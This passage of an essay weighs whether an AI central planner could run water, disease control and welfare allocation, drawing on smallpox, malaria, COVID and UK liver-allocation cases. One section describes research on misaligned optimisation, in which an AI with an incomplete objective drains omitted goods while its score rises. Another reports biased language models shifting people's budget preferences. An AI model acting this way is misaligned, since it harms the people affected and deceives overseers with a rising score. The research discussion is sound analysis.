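Models like Flint's are now fairly common. In March 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency published a short guide to them, EPA (2025), which recommends the same cycle of predicting, inspecting and updating. AECOM reports in *Denver Water's Lead Reduction Program* that it has built its own machine-learning model to find Denver's lead pipes.

AI can also help find leaks by analysing sound and pressure in the pipes. Roland Liemberger and Alan Wyatt estimated in 2019 that utilities lose about 126 billion cubic metres of water a year, about 30 percent of what they supply, to leaks, theft and faulty meters. A crew that can mend 400 leaks a year won't be able to mend more with the software, but it will save more water if it knows which leaks are largest.

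Better forecasts could bring quicker gains at dams. Operators often have to keep part of a reservoir empty in winter in case of floods, even when no storm is coming. At Lake Mendocino in California, the US Army Corps of Engineers let operators keep more water when the forecast was dry. By the end of the 2020 rainy season, the lake held about 14 million cubic metres more water than it would have under the old rules, an increase of about a fifth.

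That trial relied on conventional weather forecasts. AI has since improved them. Europe's main forecasting centre began running an AI model regularly in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 percent on some measures. A planner could probably bring such rules to many more reservoirs within a few years, since they mainly require good forecasts and permission to use them. No government appears to have let an AI divide up a whole river's water. Replacing pipes would take longer. Flint, a city of about 80,000 people, needed ten years to replace its lead lines, even with state and federal money.

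## Would a single planner control disease better?

Supporters of central direction have good reason to cite smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated. In 1967 it infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people and killed 1.5 to 2 million of them. A campaign coordinated by WHO had eliminated it by 1977.

### Smallpox and ring vaccination

When WHO's intensified programme began on 1 January 1967, smallpox was endemic in 31 countries and territories. The last natural outbreak came in Somalia in October 1977. According to *Lessons and Benefits* (1988), a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, donors and WHO spent $98 million over 13 years, and the affected countries spent about $200 million. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to keep the disease out.

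Some of the work had to be done centrally. When WHO began testing vaccine from more than 40 countries, fewer than 10 percent of the samples were good enough. Cohen (2019) reports in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* that 96 percent of batches passed by 1976. The Geneva office also kept a reserve of vaccine and needles it could send out within 48 hours.

But WHO could not run the campaign "like a military command", in the official history's phrase. It could only persuade governments, and this wasted money. In the early 1960s its office for the Americas spread vaccination funds across the whole region, although Brazil was the only country there with endemic smallpox. Donald Henderson, who directed the programme from Geneva, later sent that office extra money in the hope that it would go to Brazil, but less than half did. A planner with authority over the budget could have quickly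 redirected the money to Brazil.

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population. If each sick person infects *R* others when nobody is immune, then a sick person infects *R*(1 − *v*) others when a share *v* of people are immune. An outbreak shrinks once that number falls below 1, which happens when

*v* > 1 − 1/*R*

*Smallpox Eradication* (Breman, 2021) puts *R* for smallpox at three to six, so the threshold lies between 67 and 83 percent. The formula assumes that people mix evenly, but a country could vaccinate 80 percent of its people and still have whole villages where almost nobody is immune.

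A vaccine shortage led to a better method of controlling smallpox. In December 1966 William Foege, an American epidemiologist in eastern Nigeria, confirmed an outbreak and then learned that he would get no more vaccine, according to his account in Emory University's *The smallpox chronicles*. Missionaries in the area talked by radio at seven every evening, so he gave each of them a section of the map and asked them to send runners to every village. By the next evening's call he knew where the cases were. His team used most of the vaccine in those villages and the rest in three places where the virus seemed likely to spread next, based on family ties and market days. The outbreak stopped within four weeks.

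This became known as ring vaccination, because vaccinators protect the people around each case. The health ministry of eastern Nigeria agreed to try it across the region, which had 12 million people, and within five months the teams were working on the last known outbreak there. Vaccinating 80 percent of the population would have taken 9.6 million doses.

The American planners had treated this kind of work as secondary. In their 1966 manual, quoted in *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, they told countries with many cases to investigate only a few outbreaks until mass vaccination had reduced the number of cases. An AI might have discovered ring vaccination in a simulation, but only if it knew that smallpox spread more slowly than most experts thought. It would also have needed to know about the missionaries' radio calls, which are the sort of local fact Hayek had in mind.

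Many health authorities, including India's, did not want to give up mass vaccination, and WHO spent years persuading them, which Foege could not have done alone. Breman, who worked on the campaign in West Africa, credits both strong leadership in Geneva and ideas from the field, which he thinks were the best ones. A single planner would have prevented the discovery if it had enforced its manual in December 1966, but if it had allowed the experiment, it could have spread the result much faster than WHO did.

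The smallpox campaign also gives some reason to think that decision-making can be the main shortage. Henderson found that most affected countries needed to spend little more than they already did on smallpox control, not counting donated vaccine. They had plenty of idle health workers but too few people to direct them. Governments would readily add hundreds of vaccinators but resisted hiring even one more senior supervisor. An AI could do a good part of a supervisor's job, such as noticing that one team's vaccinations keep failing, but it could do less of the constant travelling that the best supervisors did.

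Some vaccinators used force. Stanley Music, an epidemiologist in the Bangladesh programme, described breaking down locked doors and said of villagers, "When they ran, we chased." Force could work against smallpox because one good vaccination protects a person for years. Cohen thinks it would be unwise against malaria, where health workers need the same families to cooperate repeatedly.

### The malaria plan

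WHO had already tried to eradicate malaria, with more money and a much stricter plan. From 1955 the campaign relied on spraying the inside walls of houses with DDT, which kills mosquitoes that rest there. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) says the campaign's central assumption was that experts already knew everything they needed, so research was unnecessary and local staff must not depart from the plan.

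Countries received international money only if they adopted that plan. They stopped draining marshes and stopped promoting protection from mosquito bites, and at first the campaign considered even malaria drugs unnecessary. WHO preferred to train new, young staff because experienced malaria specialists kept changing the strategy to suit local conditions.

Mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT by 1951, before the campaign began. In southern Mexico, researchers later confirmed that mosquitoes avoided the sprayed walls. Managers asked for exact rules on when to stop spraying, and WHO's experts suggested fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, later lowered to 0.1. Managers treated this as a fixed threshold, although the experts had meant it as a guide that depended on the quality of local health services.

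Sri Lanka had been a model for the rest of the world, with only 17 malaria cases in 1963. Its surveillance system then failed to respond to four years of worsening figures, and in 1969 the country had more than half a million cases. The campaign had also lost most of its special WHO malaria funding in 1963, when the United States, which had provided more than 85 percent of it, stopped contributing.

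In 1969 WHO's member states accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria soon. The eradication campaign had succeeded in 25 countries, according to *The Global Health System*, but most of these were fairly rich, were islands or had good health services. It had left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start, because nobody knew how to stop transmission there.

Central planning was only partly to blame, because malaria is also harder to eradicate than smallpox. Smallpox causes an unmistakable rash, has no animal host and does not spread from people without symptoms. None of this is true of malaria, which also had no vaccine in the 1950s. An AI that read Sri Lanka's reports every week would probably have raised the alarm by 1965. But reading reports faster would not have answered questions the campaign had chosen not to investigate, so a planner also has to spend part of its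 budget on looking for its own mistakes.

### How Eva chose whom to test

Greece's border-testing system in 2020, nicknamed Eva, did spend part of its budget this way. Greece had reopened to tourists but could test fewer than one in five at the height of the season. From 6 August to 1 November, Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, who designed and ran it with the Greek government, describe a daily cycle:

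1. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and its members' ages and sexes. About 42,000 forms a day came in during August and September.
2. Once a week, Eva sorted travellers into types. A type was usually a country, but Eva split off a region if recent tests suggested that it was riskier. Age and sex never produced a separate type that summer.
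3. Every day, Eva estimated the infection rate for each type from the latest 14 days of results. Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so a handful of tests could easily mislead. Where it had few results, Eva moved its estimate towards the average of similar travellers.
4. Eva divided the tests at each airport, port and land crossing among the types arriving there.
5. Laboratories returned results within two days, and Eva updated its estimates.

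The fourth step has to balance catching infections today against learning which travellers are likely to be infected. Suppose 4 of the last 1,000 travellers tested from one country were infected, and none of the last 50 from another. Fifty tests are so few that the second country's true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 percent, and testing only travellers from the first country would never reveal this. Eva therefore gave each type of traveller a score that rose with its estimated infection rate and with the uncertainty of that estimate. It also took account of tests still in the laboratory, so that it wouldn't keep assigning more tests to gather the same information.

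To estimate what other methods would have found, Bastani and colleagues gave more weight to infected travellers whom Eva had been unlikely to pick. The table shows how many infections Eva caught for each one another method would have caught with the same number of tests:

| | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrivals tested | 18 percent | 31 percent |
| Compared with random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
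| Compared with targeting by a country's reported cases | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Compared with targeting by its share of positive tests | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Eva's advantage was largest when tests were scarcest, and it would disappear if Greece could test everyone. Eva's designers made these estimates themselves and kept the actual number of infections confidential, but the method is sound and the gain over random testing is large.

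Eva also avoided some of the problems planners have when they rely on other people's reports. Models that used only countries' published figures predicted infection among travellers from those countries barely better than chance, and published cases typically lagged nine days behind Eva's border test results. A border is an unusually good place to collect data because every traveller has to pass through it. A planner would find it much harder to test a random sample of villagers every day.

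Eva could recommend requiring travellers from a risky country to show a negative test before departure, but the government made the decision. The requirement cut travel from such a country by about 39 percent. The designers wanted a fixed rule for weighing infections against tourism, but officials preferred to keep some flexibility, so Eva never had a complete objective function. It also had no control over infections inside Greece, which went into a national lockdown on 7 November.

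### Zero-COVID in China

For almost three years, China's government tried to stop COVID by controlling who could leave home. It closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January 2020, and later used mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns wherever cases appeared. This worked very well at first. By the end of 2021, China had reported fewer than 5,000 COVID deaths, while the United States had reported more than 800,000. Most people in China could go to work, school and restaurants during much of that time, and China's economy grew in 2020 while most others shrank.

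China's official count is doubtful, but other evidence also suggests that few people died. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang et al., 2023) estimated deaths from how often people searched online for mourning and funeral terms, and found about 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal between January 2020 and November 2022.

The Omicron variant spread so easily that keeping cases near zero became much more expensive. In spring 2022 the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents to their homes for about two months, and some ran short of food. Earlier, a hospital in Xi'an had turned away a heavily pregnant woman because her COVID test was out of date, and she lost the baby. China's economy grew by only 3 percent in 2022, against a target of about 5.5 percent. After a fire killed ten people in Urumqi that November, many Chinese blamed lockdown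 barriers for slowing the rescue, and protests spread to other cities.

The government abandoned the policy on 7 December 2022, at the start of winter. In May, Chinese researchers had published a model projecting that an uncontrolled Omicron wave would kill about 1.55 million people, and had described how the country could reopen more safely. A billion people were fully vaccinated by September 2021, but only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster by November 2022. The government never approved foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens. It had made whole cities queue for tests, so it could surely have run a much bigger drive to vaccinate old people.

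After China ended its zero-COVID policy, about 90 percent of the population caught COVID within weeks. The authorities reported about 81,000 hospital deaths by the end of January. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews four national estimates of deaths above the normal number, which range from 0.71 to 1.87 million. The highest comes from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao and colleagues, 2023). *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates 1.41 million COVID deaths, using a model of how the virus spread.

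Fung and colleagues judge all four national estimates to have a high risk of bias, because the researchers had to work from web searches, obituaries or family surveys. Official death records were available for one district of Shanghai, which had 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks when researchers expected about 7,650. That district may not represent the country, but its death count makes the official national total very hard to believe.

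Huang and colleagues subtract their own low estimate of deaths in the exit wave, 0.71 million, from the 1.48 million and conclude that China saved about 767,000 lives. With Xiao's estimate of 1.87 million, the same subtraction gives a net loss of 390,000 lives. But both calculations compare China with a world that had no pandemic. If people in China had died of COVID at the American rate up to the end of 2022, about 4.6 million would have died. Zero-COVID therefore probably saved millions of lives, and a better-prepared exit could have saved several hundred thousand more.

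New Zealand also kept the virus out at first. It vaccinated most of its people before letting the virus spread in early 2022, and its total deaths over the first three years of the pandemic were close to normal. Being a remote country of five million people helped. Still, its government acted quickly while facing an election, courts and an opposition, so fast control of an epidemic does not require a planner that nobody can overrule.

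### Red codes in Henan

In China, people had to show a health code on their phones to travel or enter public places. A green code let them through, while a red one marked them as an infection risk and could send them into quarantine. In June 2022, after four banks in Henan province had blocked withdrawals, customers began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest, and their codes turned red. Zhang, in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*, reports that this happened to more than 1,000 people, while Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) puts the number in the thousands.

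Two officials had made the decision and told three others to carry it out. One of the three ran the city's "stability maintenance" department, and another worked at its data bureau, according to the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone. The authorities punished all five, and at least one lost their job. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that three weeks later, more depositors' codes turned red. Many said the codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline.

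To do this, the officials needed only access to a system that people already had to obey for a good reason. They didn't have to break into the app or improve its algorithm. Depositors could expose the false codes because so many of them saw their codes change at the same time. If officials had targeted one person, that person could hardly have proved that the red code was false.

### Finding treatments

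AI already helps doctors find disease. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent fewer readings. In text conversations with actors playing patients, Google's AMIE system made more accurate diagnoses than primary-care doctors. Since 2021 WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which is useful in clinics that have an X-ray machine but no radiologist.

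Researchers are also using AI to find possible drugs and vaccines. Insilico Medicine used it to develop rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, which gave promising results in a 2025 trial of only 71 patients. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, helped Oxford researchers work out the structure of a malaria protein that a vaccine could target. More candidates will probably follow quickly, and if Amodei is right, decades of medical progress could arrive in 5 to 10 years.

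Medical research doesn't need a single planner. Companies and universities can search for drugs separately, and thousands of groups trying different ideas may well find more drugs than a single plan would. A planner could still help by paying for work that markets neglect, such as drugs for diseases of the poor, and by running larger trials that compare treatments properly, but governments and charities can already do both.

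### Delivering them

Measles shows how far the delivery of a vaccine can lag behind its discovery. Doctors have had a cheap and effective measles vaccine since the 1960s, yet WHO estimates that the disease killed about 95,000 people in 2024, mostly young children. Breman puts *R* for measles at about 12, so the formula used for smallpox implies that 92 percent of people must be immune to stop its spread. The vaccine doesn't work for everyone, so health agencies aim for 95 percent coverage with two doses. In 2024, 84 percent of the world's children had received one dose and 76 percent had received both.

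A planner could do a lot by targeting vaccination better. Like Foege, it could look for places where few children are immune instead of raising average immunity everywhere. It could find these places using birth records, phone surveys and small outbreaks, then send vaccinators before the next outbreak. This would take months rather than decades wherever vaccinators can travel safely.

Malaria control needs more staff and money. Children need four doses of the vaccine, the last about a year after the third. If 90 percent of the children due at each visit turn up, only 66 percent will get all four. An AI could send reminders and schedule the visits well, but each visit still needs a nurse and vaccine that has been kept cold. More nets, drugs and nurses would save lives without any new invention, but the world spent about $3.9 billion fighting malaria in 2024, less than half of what WHO had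 said it would need in 2025.

The smallpox campaign had trouble keeping donors interested for more than about six years, and the polio campaign has been running since 1988. In 2024 wild polio paralysed 99 people, all in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The international eradication programme then planned to cut its 2026 budget by 40 percent because donors were giving less. Stopping just before eradication is a poor way to save money, because the virus can spread back to countries that had eliminated it. A planner with its own revenue could avoid such cuts, and this may be its clearest advantage over the present system.

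Money and clinics aren't enough to control a disease when parents refuse to vaccinate their children. Canada has plenty of both, but it lost its measles-free status in November 2025 after an outbreak that lasted more than a year, mostly among unvaccinated people. A planner could make vaccination compulsory, which raises coverage in some places but hardens resistance in others. It would probably do better to work through doctors and religious leaders whom parents already trust, as Foege did in Nigeria.

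Governments can also destroy that trust. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden's family. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that after the story came out, childhood vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, compared with districts with little. Some of the missed vaccinations were against polio. A planner that ran both the clinics and the police would give parents everywhere a similar reason for suspicion, and officials would need more than a promise to convince them that it kept the two separate.

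## What one objective leaves out

A planner in charge of both clinics and food has to compare the value of a vaccination with that of a sack of maize, and account for whether a sack counts for more in one household than in another. To do this, it needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's welfare into one score.

Suppose a planner has 100 units of medicine to share between two people. Ana gains 3 points of welfare from each unit, while Ben gains only 1, perhaps because he has a second illness. A planner that maximises the total gives Ana everything. One that makes the worse-off person as well off as possible gives her 25 units and Ben 75, so that each has 75 points. Economists describe the rules between these extremes with a number, ε, for how much the planner minds inequality. The planner maximises the sum of *w*^(1 − ε)/(1 − ε), where *w* is each person's welfare,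 or the sum of ln(*w*) when ε is 1:

| ε | Units for Ana | Units for Ben | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 37 | 63 | 110 | 63 | 173 |
| No limit | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 150 |

The facts about Ana and Ben are the same in every row, so better facts wouldn't tell us which row to choose. Some thinkers have tried to answer that by asking what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be Ana or Ben. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would want the highest average, which leads to the top row. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people making a lifelong, binding choice would guard against the worst outcome, which leads to the bottom row. They disagree about how much risk it is reasonable to take, which is much the same question as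 how large ε should be.

The 3 and the 1 are also doubtful, because nobody can measure two people's welfare on the same scale. If another survey valued each of Ben's units at 4 points, the rule in the top row would give him everything instead. The rule in the middle row gives each of them 50 units whatever the scale, but that also means it doesn't account for Ben's second illness.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's paradox

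A planner could avoid measuring welfare by asking people only to rank the options. Suppose three districts of equal size disagree about what to build next:

| | Favourite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Wells | Clinic | Road |
| Centre | Clinic | Road | Wells |
| South | Road | Wells | Clinic |

Two of the three districts prefer the wells to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the road, and two prefer the road to the wells. So whichever one the planner builds, a majority of districts would prefer one of the other two.

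In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. When there are three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for society and also meet these conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, society's ranking does too.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
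- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow's theorem shows that no planner could always work out "what the people want" from rankings alone. The theorem doesn't apply to a planner that also uses information about how much people gain or lose, but that planner again faces the problem of Ana's and Ben's scales. Rankings are also enough for some kinds of question. If people disagree only about how big a grain reserve should be, and each likes a size less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting settles on the middle view. The theorem applies to parliaments too, so it isn't an argument against AI planners in particular.

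Amartya Sen described a different conflict in 1970. A prudish man and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, the lewd man does and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

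A planner can't always both respect private choices and grant what everyone wants, because people have wishes about one another's lives. To satisfy every wish, it would have to count what the neighbours think of somebody's diet or marriage. In Amartya Sen's example, a prude and a less prudish man would both rather the prude read a racy novel than the other man, but if each chose for himself, only the other man would read it. Sen's critics reply that the two could make a deal, but somebody would then have to check that the prude was really reading. A planner could instead treat private choices as constraints, separate from the score it tries to maximise, and accept that it will sometimes miss a change everybody would have liked.

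### A wetland with no weight

Two farm districts and a wetland share 100 units of river water. Write *a* and *b* for the farms' water and *c* for the wetland's, and suppose that people's welfare is

3 ln(*a*) + 5 ln(*b*) + 2 ln(*c*)

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The best plan gives 30 units to the first district, 50 to the second and 20 to the wetland, because the last unit is worth 0.1 points in all three places. If whoever writes the objective forgets the wetland, the best plan gives the districts 37.5 and 62.5 units and the wetland nothing.

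The mistake can look like a success for a long time. Suppose the wetland has 60 units at the start and the planner moves water to the farms little by little:

| Water left in the wetland | Score the planner sees | People's actual welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24.2 | 32.4 |
| 20 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| 4 | 31.2 | 34.0 |
| 1 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| 0 | 31.5 | Falls without limit |

A trial that ended with 20 units in the wetland would have shown no problem. After that point, the planner's score keeps rising while people become worse off.

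*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people want more of several things that compete for limited resources, and an AI's objective includes only some of them. If the AI settles on a final plan, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because, if any water remained in the wetland, the AI could raise its score by moving a little to a farm, so the plan wouldn't be final.

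This result alone doesn't mean the omission does harm. If a dry wetland harmed people by only 1 point, draining it would be right, since the farms gain 1.8 points from its last 20 units. Some Soviet experts reasoned this way about the Aral Sea.

To prove that the harm can be unlimited, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume two more conditions. The first is that pushing any one thing to an extreme is either physically impossible or bad for people overall, which is usually true when each extra unit of a good adds less value than the last. The second is that some omitted thing can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. Under these added conditions, the AI will eventually push welfare below any given level, whichever things its objective mentions. The theorem concerns an AI that keeps optimising indefinitely, so a planner with limited reach, or one that people stop early, may still do good.

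One remedy is to make the planner leave everything outside its objective unchanged. But that would keep the wetland at 60 units and give up the early gains, and the planner would need to know about everything it mustn't touch. A rough minimum works surprisingly well here, though someone has to think of the wetland before they can set one. If the planner must leave at least 15 units in the wetland, welfare is 35.7 points, almost as high as under the best plan.

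Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people revise the objective at regular intervals, so that it always includes the things for which one more unit matters most. They prove that each step then makes people better off, as long as the AI wastes nothing, people can still revise the objective, and they do so often enough relative to how fast the AI changes the world.

Writing a complete objective at the outset is probably hopeless. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it to writing a contract that covers every possible event. Human contracts leave most things out and still work, because people fill the gaps from law and custom. A haulier who agrees to deliver by Friday knows not to drive through a crowd to do it. The paper calls for researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in the same way. Recent language models can do much of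 this, but law and custom give little guidance on how to weigh cotton production against the loss of a wetland.

### How the UK ranks liver patients

A planner often has no data on what people want, so it uses a measurable proxy. The UK's system for allocating livers, for example, uses survival over five years as a proxy for years of life gained.

Before March 2018, donor livers in the United Kingdom went to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its own patients by need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). That month the national transplant service began offering many livers to named patients across the country, ranked by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the expected benefits as more years of life from the livers and fewer deaths on the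 waiting list.

For each patient, NHS Blood and Transplant estimates survival over the next five years with that particular liver and subtracts estimated survival over the same five years without it. The designers chose five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up was not. Modelling of patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit produced these medians, in days:

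| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with one | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

With a transplant, both groups get most of the five years, so the score depends almost entirely on how soon a patient would die without one. Suppose the younger patient would live 30 years with the liver and the older one 12. The younger patient would gain about 28 years over a lifetime and the older one about 11, yet the older patient would get the first offer.

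Giving priority to whoever is in most danger is defensible, but it can conflict with gaining the most years of life. The estimates of danger are also questionable, because the two age groups in Edinburgh were equally ill on the standard measures of liver disease and the waiting-list data behind the predictions may be biased.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group warned in 2015 that the five-year limit would undervalue younger people. They also describe the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whom the *Financial Times* interviewed in 2023. She found out about the score by accident, and her liver doctors knew little about it. No doctor could override it, and there was no appeals process. She learned how much her age counted against her from a web calculator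 that a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, had built with his team.

The score also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. During the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. The transplant service revised the score in October 2022. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues argued for formulas that patients and doctors can understand.

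Defenders of the score point out that fewer people have died waiting, but the official figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the change, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent. Some of the improvement may come from sharing livers nationally rather than from the formula.

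In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (April 2025), seven patient groups asked for a longer horizon, a review of the age weighting and independent checks of the calculation. They accepted that deaths had fallen, but objected that the score counts only survival. It doesn't count the suffering of one patient who itched day and night until she could barely sleep, or of another who waited more than three years, too ill to work for much of that time.

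The official review has since recommended that a revised scheme not use age at all, according to PSC Support's *Response to the NLOS Review*. This should stop age from directly lowering younger patients' scores. But the scores still wouldn't count the decades of life these patients stand to gain. Counting them would take longer follow-up data or an explicit decision to give those years more weight.

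The transplant service has already changed its rule for hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the service announced that children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts from the following week. Children had been waiting five times as long as adults. Doctors and families had campaigned against the old rule, which they could do because they knew what it was and who could change it.

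### How language models share things out

A language model can allocate resources without a formula, so it might seem able to balance many aims by good sense. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from that year. Each model assigned questions to 12 smaller language models over about 100 rounds. Each question counted as a job, so a smaller model that received more questions had more welfare. Correct answers earned a return, and longer answers cost more.

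Shi and colleagues multiplied the return by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same and approaches 1 when one recipient has everything. They also tried some simple rules:

| Who chose the recipient | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
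| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 at high effort, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency, which leads to severe inequality. That conclusion seems too generous, because the models weren't very efficient either. None earned a return above 70, while the rule that favoured the best performers earned 122. Several leading models relied too much on the initial ratings and too little on how the recipients then performed.

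The ranking also depends on the social welfare function the researchers chose, which combines return and equality. All 20 models would beat random choice if only the return counted, but the average figures suggest that none would if equality counted twice, by squaring it. The recipients in the test are also programs, not people who could go hungry.

Small changes in instructions also altered the allocations, which is more worrying because a family's ration should not depend on how long an explanation the planner writes. Across ten models, threatening penalties for inequality raised the equality measure by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by about 6. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in one sentence, its equality measure fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

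Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, gave models a more realistic task. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 72 items in 12 areas, six times for each country. The averages for Spain were far from what European countries spend:

| Area | Models' average | Typical European share | Equal split across the 72 items |
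|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3 percent | 40 to 45 percent | 6.9 percent |
| Health | 18.6 percent | 25 to 30 percent | 15.3 percent |
| Employment | 11.2 percent | 5 to 6 percent | 9.7 percent |
| Housing | 8.7 percent | 1 to 3 percent | 9.7 percent |

On Spain's budget of $390 billion, the models' average would give pensioners about $60 billion instead of at least $156 billion. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models follow public debate, in which housing is prominent and pensions are routine. Another possible explanation is that the models spread money fairly evenly across the list, which had seven items for housing and only five for pensions (last column of the table). That would produce much of this pattern.

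Existing budgets aren't necessarily right, and Spain may well spend too little on housing. But people have paid into their pensions for decades and planned their lives around them, so an allocator that cut them by more than half would break promises it apparently didn't account for. The models also disagreed with each other. GPT-4o gave Spanish pensions 7.9 percent and Claude gave them 25.6 percent. DeepSeek's figure for Spanish health ranged from 7 to 24 percent between runs.

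All these models came out in 2025 or earlier, and no comparable test of newer ones appears to be public. Newer models would probably be better at identifying which recipients perform well and at looking up what pensions cost, but somebody would still have to decide how much equality is worth.

Once researchers choose an objective, a language model can search for a good policy. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small model set income tax rates for simulated workers and reached about 90 percent of the best attainable score. The researchers divided each worker's welfare by their income, so a point of welfare for someone earning $20,000 counted ten times as much as a point for someone earning $200,000. A different weighting would have led the same model to different taxes.

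### Learning the objective from people

Supporters of AI planning can reply that nobody has to write the objective, because an AI can learn it from the people it affects. The best-known attempt, by Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022. Players in an online game started with unequal sums of money and chose how much to pay into a shared fund, which then grew. An AI practised on simulated players modelled on real ones and learned to divide the fund in the way that would win the most votes.

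When real players voted, a majority preferred the AI's scheme to standard ones such as equal shares. Payouts depended on the fraction of their own money that players put in, so a poor player who gave most of a small sum did well, while players who gave very little got almost nothing back. Nobody had told the AI to reward effort. This is good evidence that an AI can find a rule that people like and experts might not have proposed.

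But Koster and colleagues did choose an objective, which was to win votes. That does little harm in a game with small stakes, but in a society a majority might vote for a scheme that takes water from a minority, and an AI very good at winning votes would find that scheme.

Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, studied participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on local projects. They gave language models real votes, statements in ordinary language, or only the voters' age, sex and education, and asked them to choose the projects that would please voters most within the budget. The models could do about as well from personal details as from votes, and sometimes better. Another language model had written the statements from the votes, so they were less realistic than residents' own words would have been.

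A planner that could read ordinary statements would help people who can't easily fill in a form. Guessing people's wishes from their age and education is riskier, because the planner would overlook a young graduate who disagrees with other young graduates. Even a planner that knew everyone's wishes perfectly would need a rule for combining them. Suppose 60 voters each support five projects in the east of a town, 40 support five in the west, and the budget covers five projects of equal cost. Maximising total support, as Damle and Faltings asked the models to do, would fund all five projects in the east. A method called equal shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support, would fund three in the east and two in the west.

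The planner may also change what people want. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people talked to a politically biased language model and then divided a budget among four areas of government. Their budgets moved towards the model's bias, even when it went against their own politics. A planner that talked to millions of people every day and then learned its objective from them might partly be learning its own bias. Sen raised the related problem that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to ask for little. A planner that gave them what they asked for would leave them poor. Young children, future generations and wetlands can't state wishes, so somebody has to speak for them.

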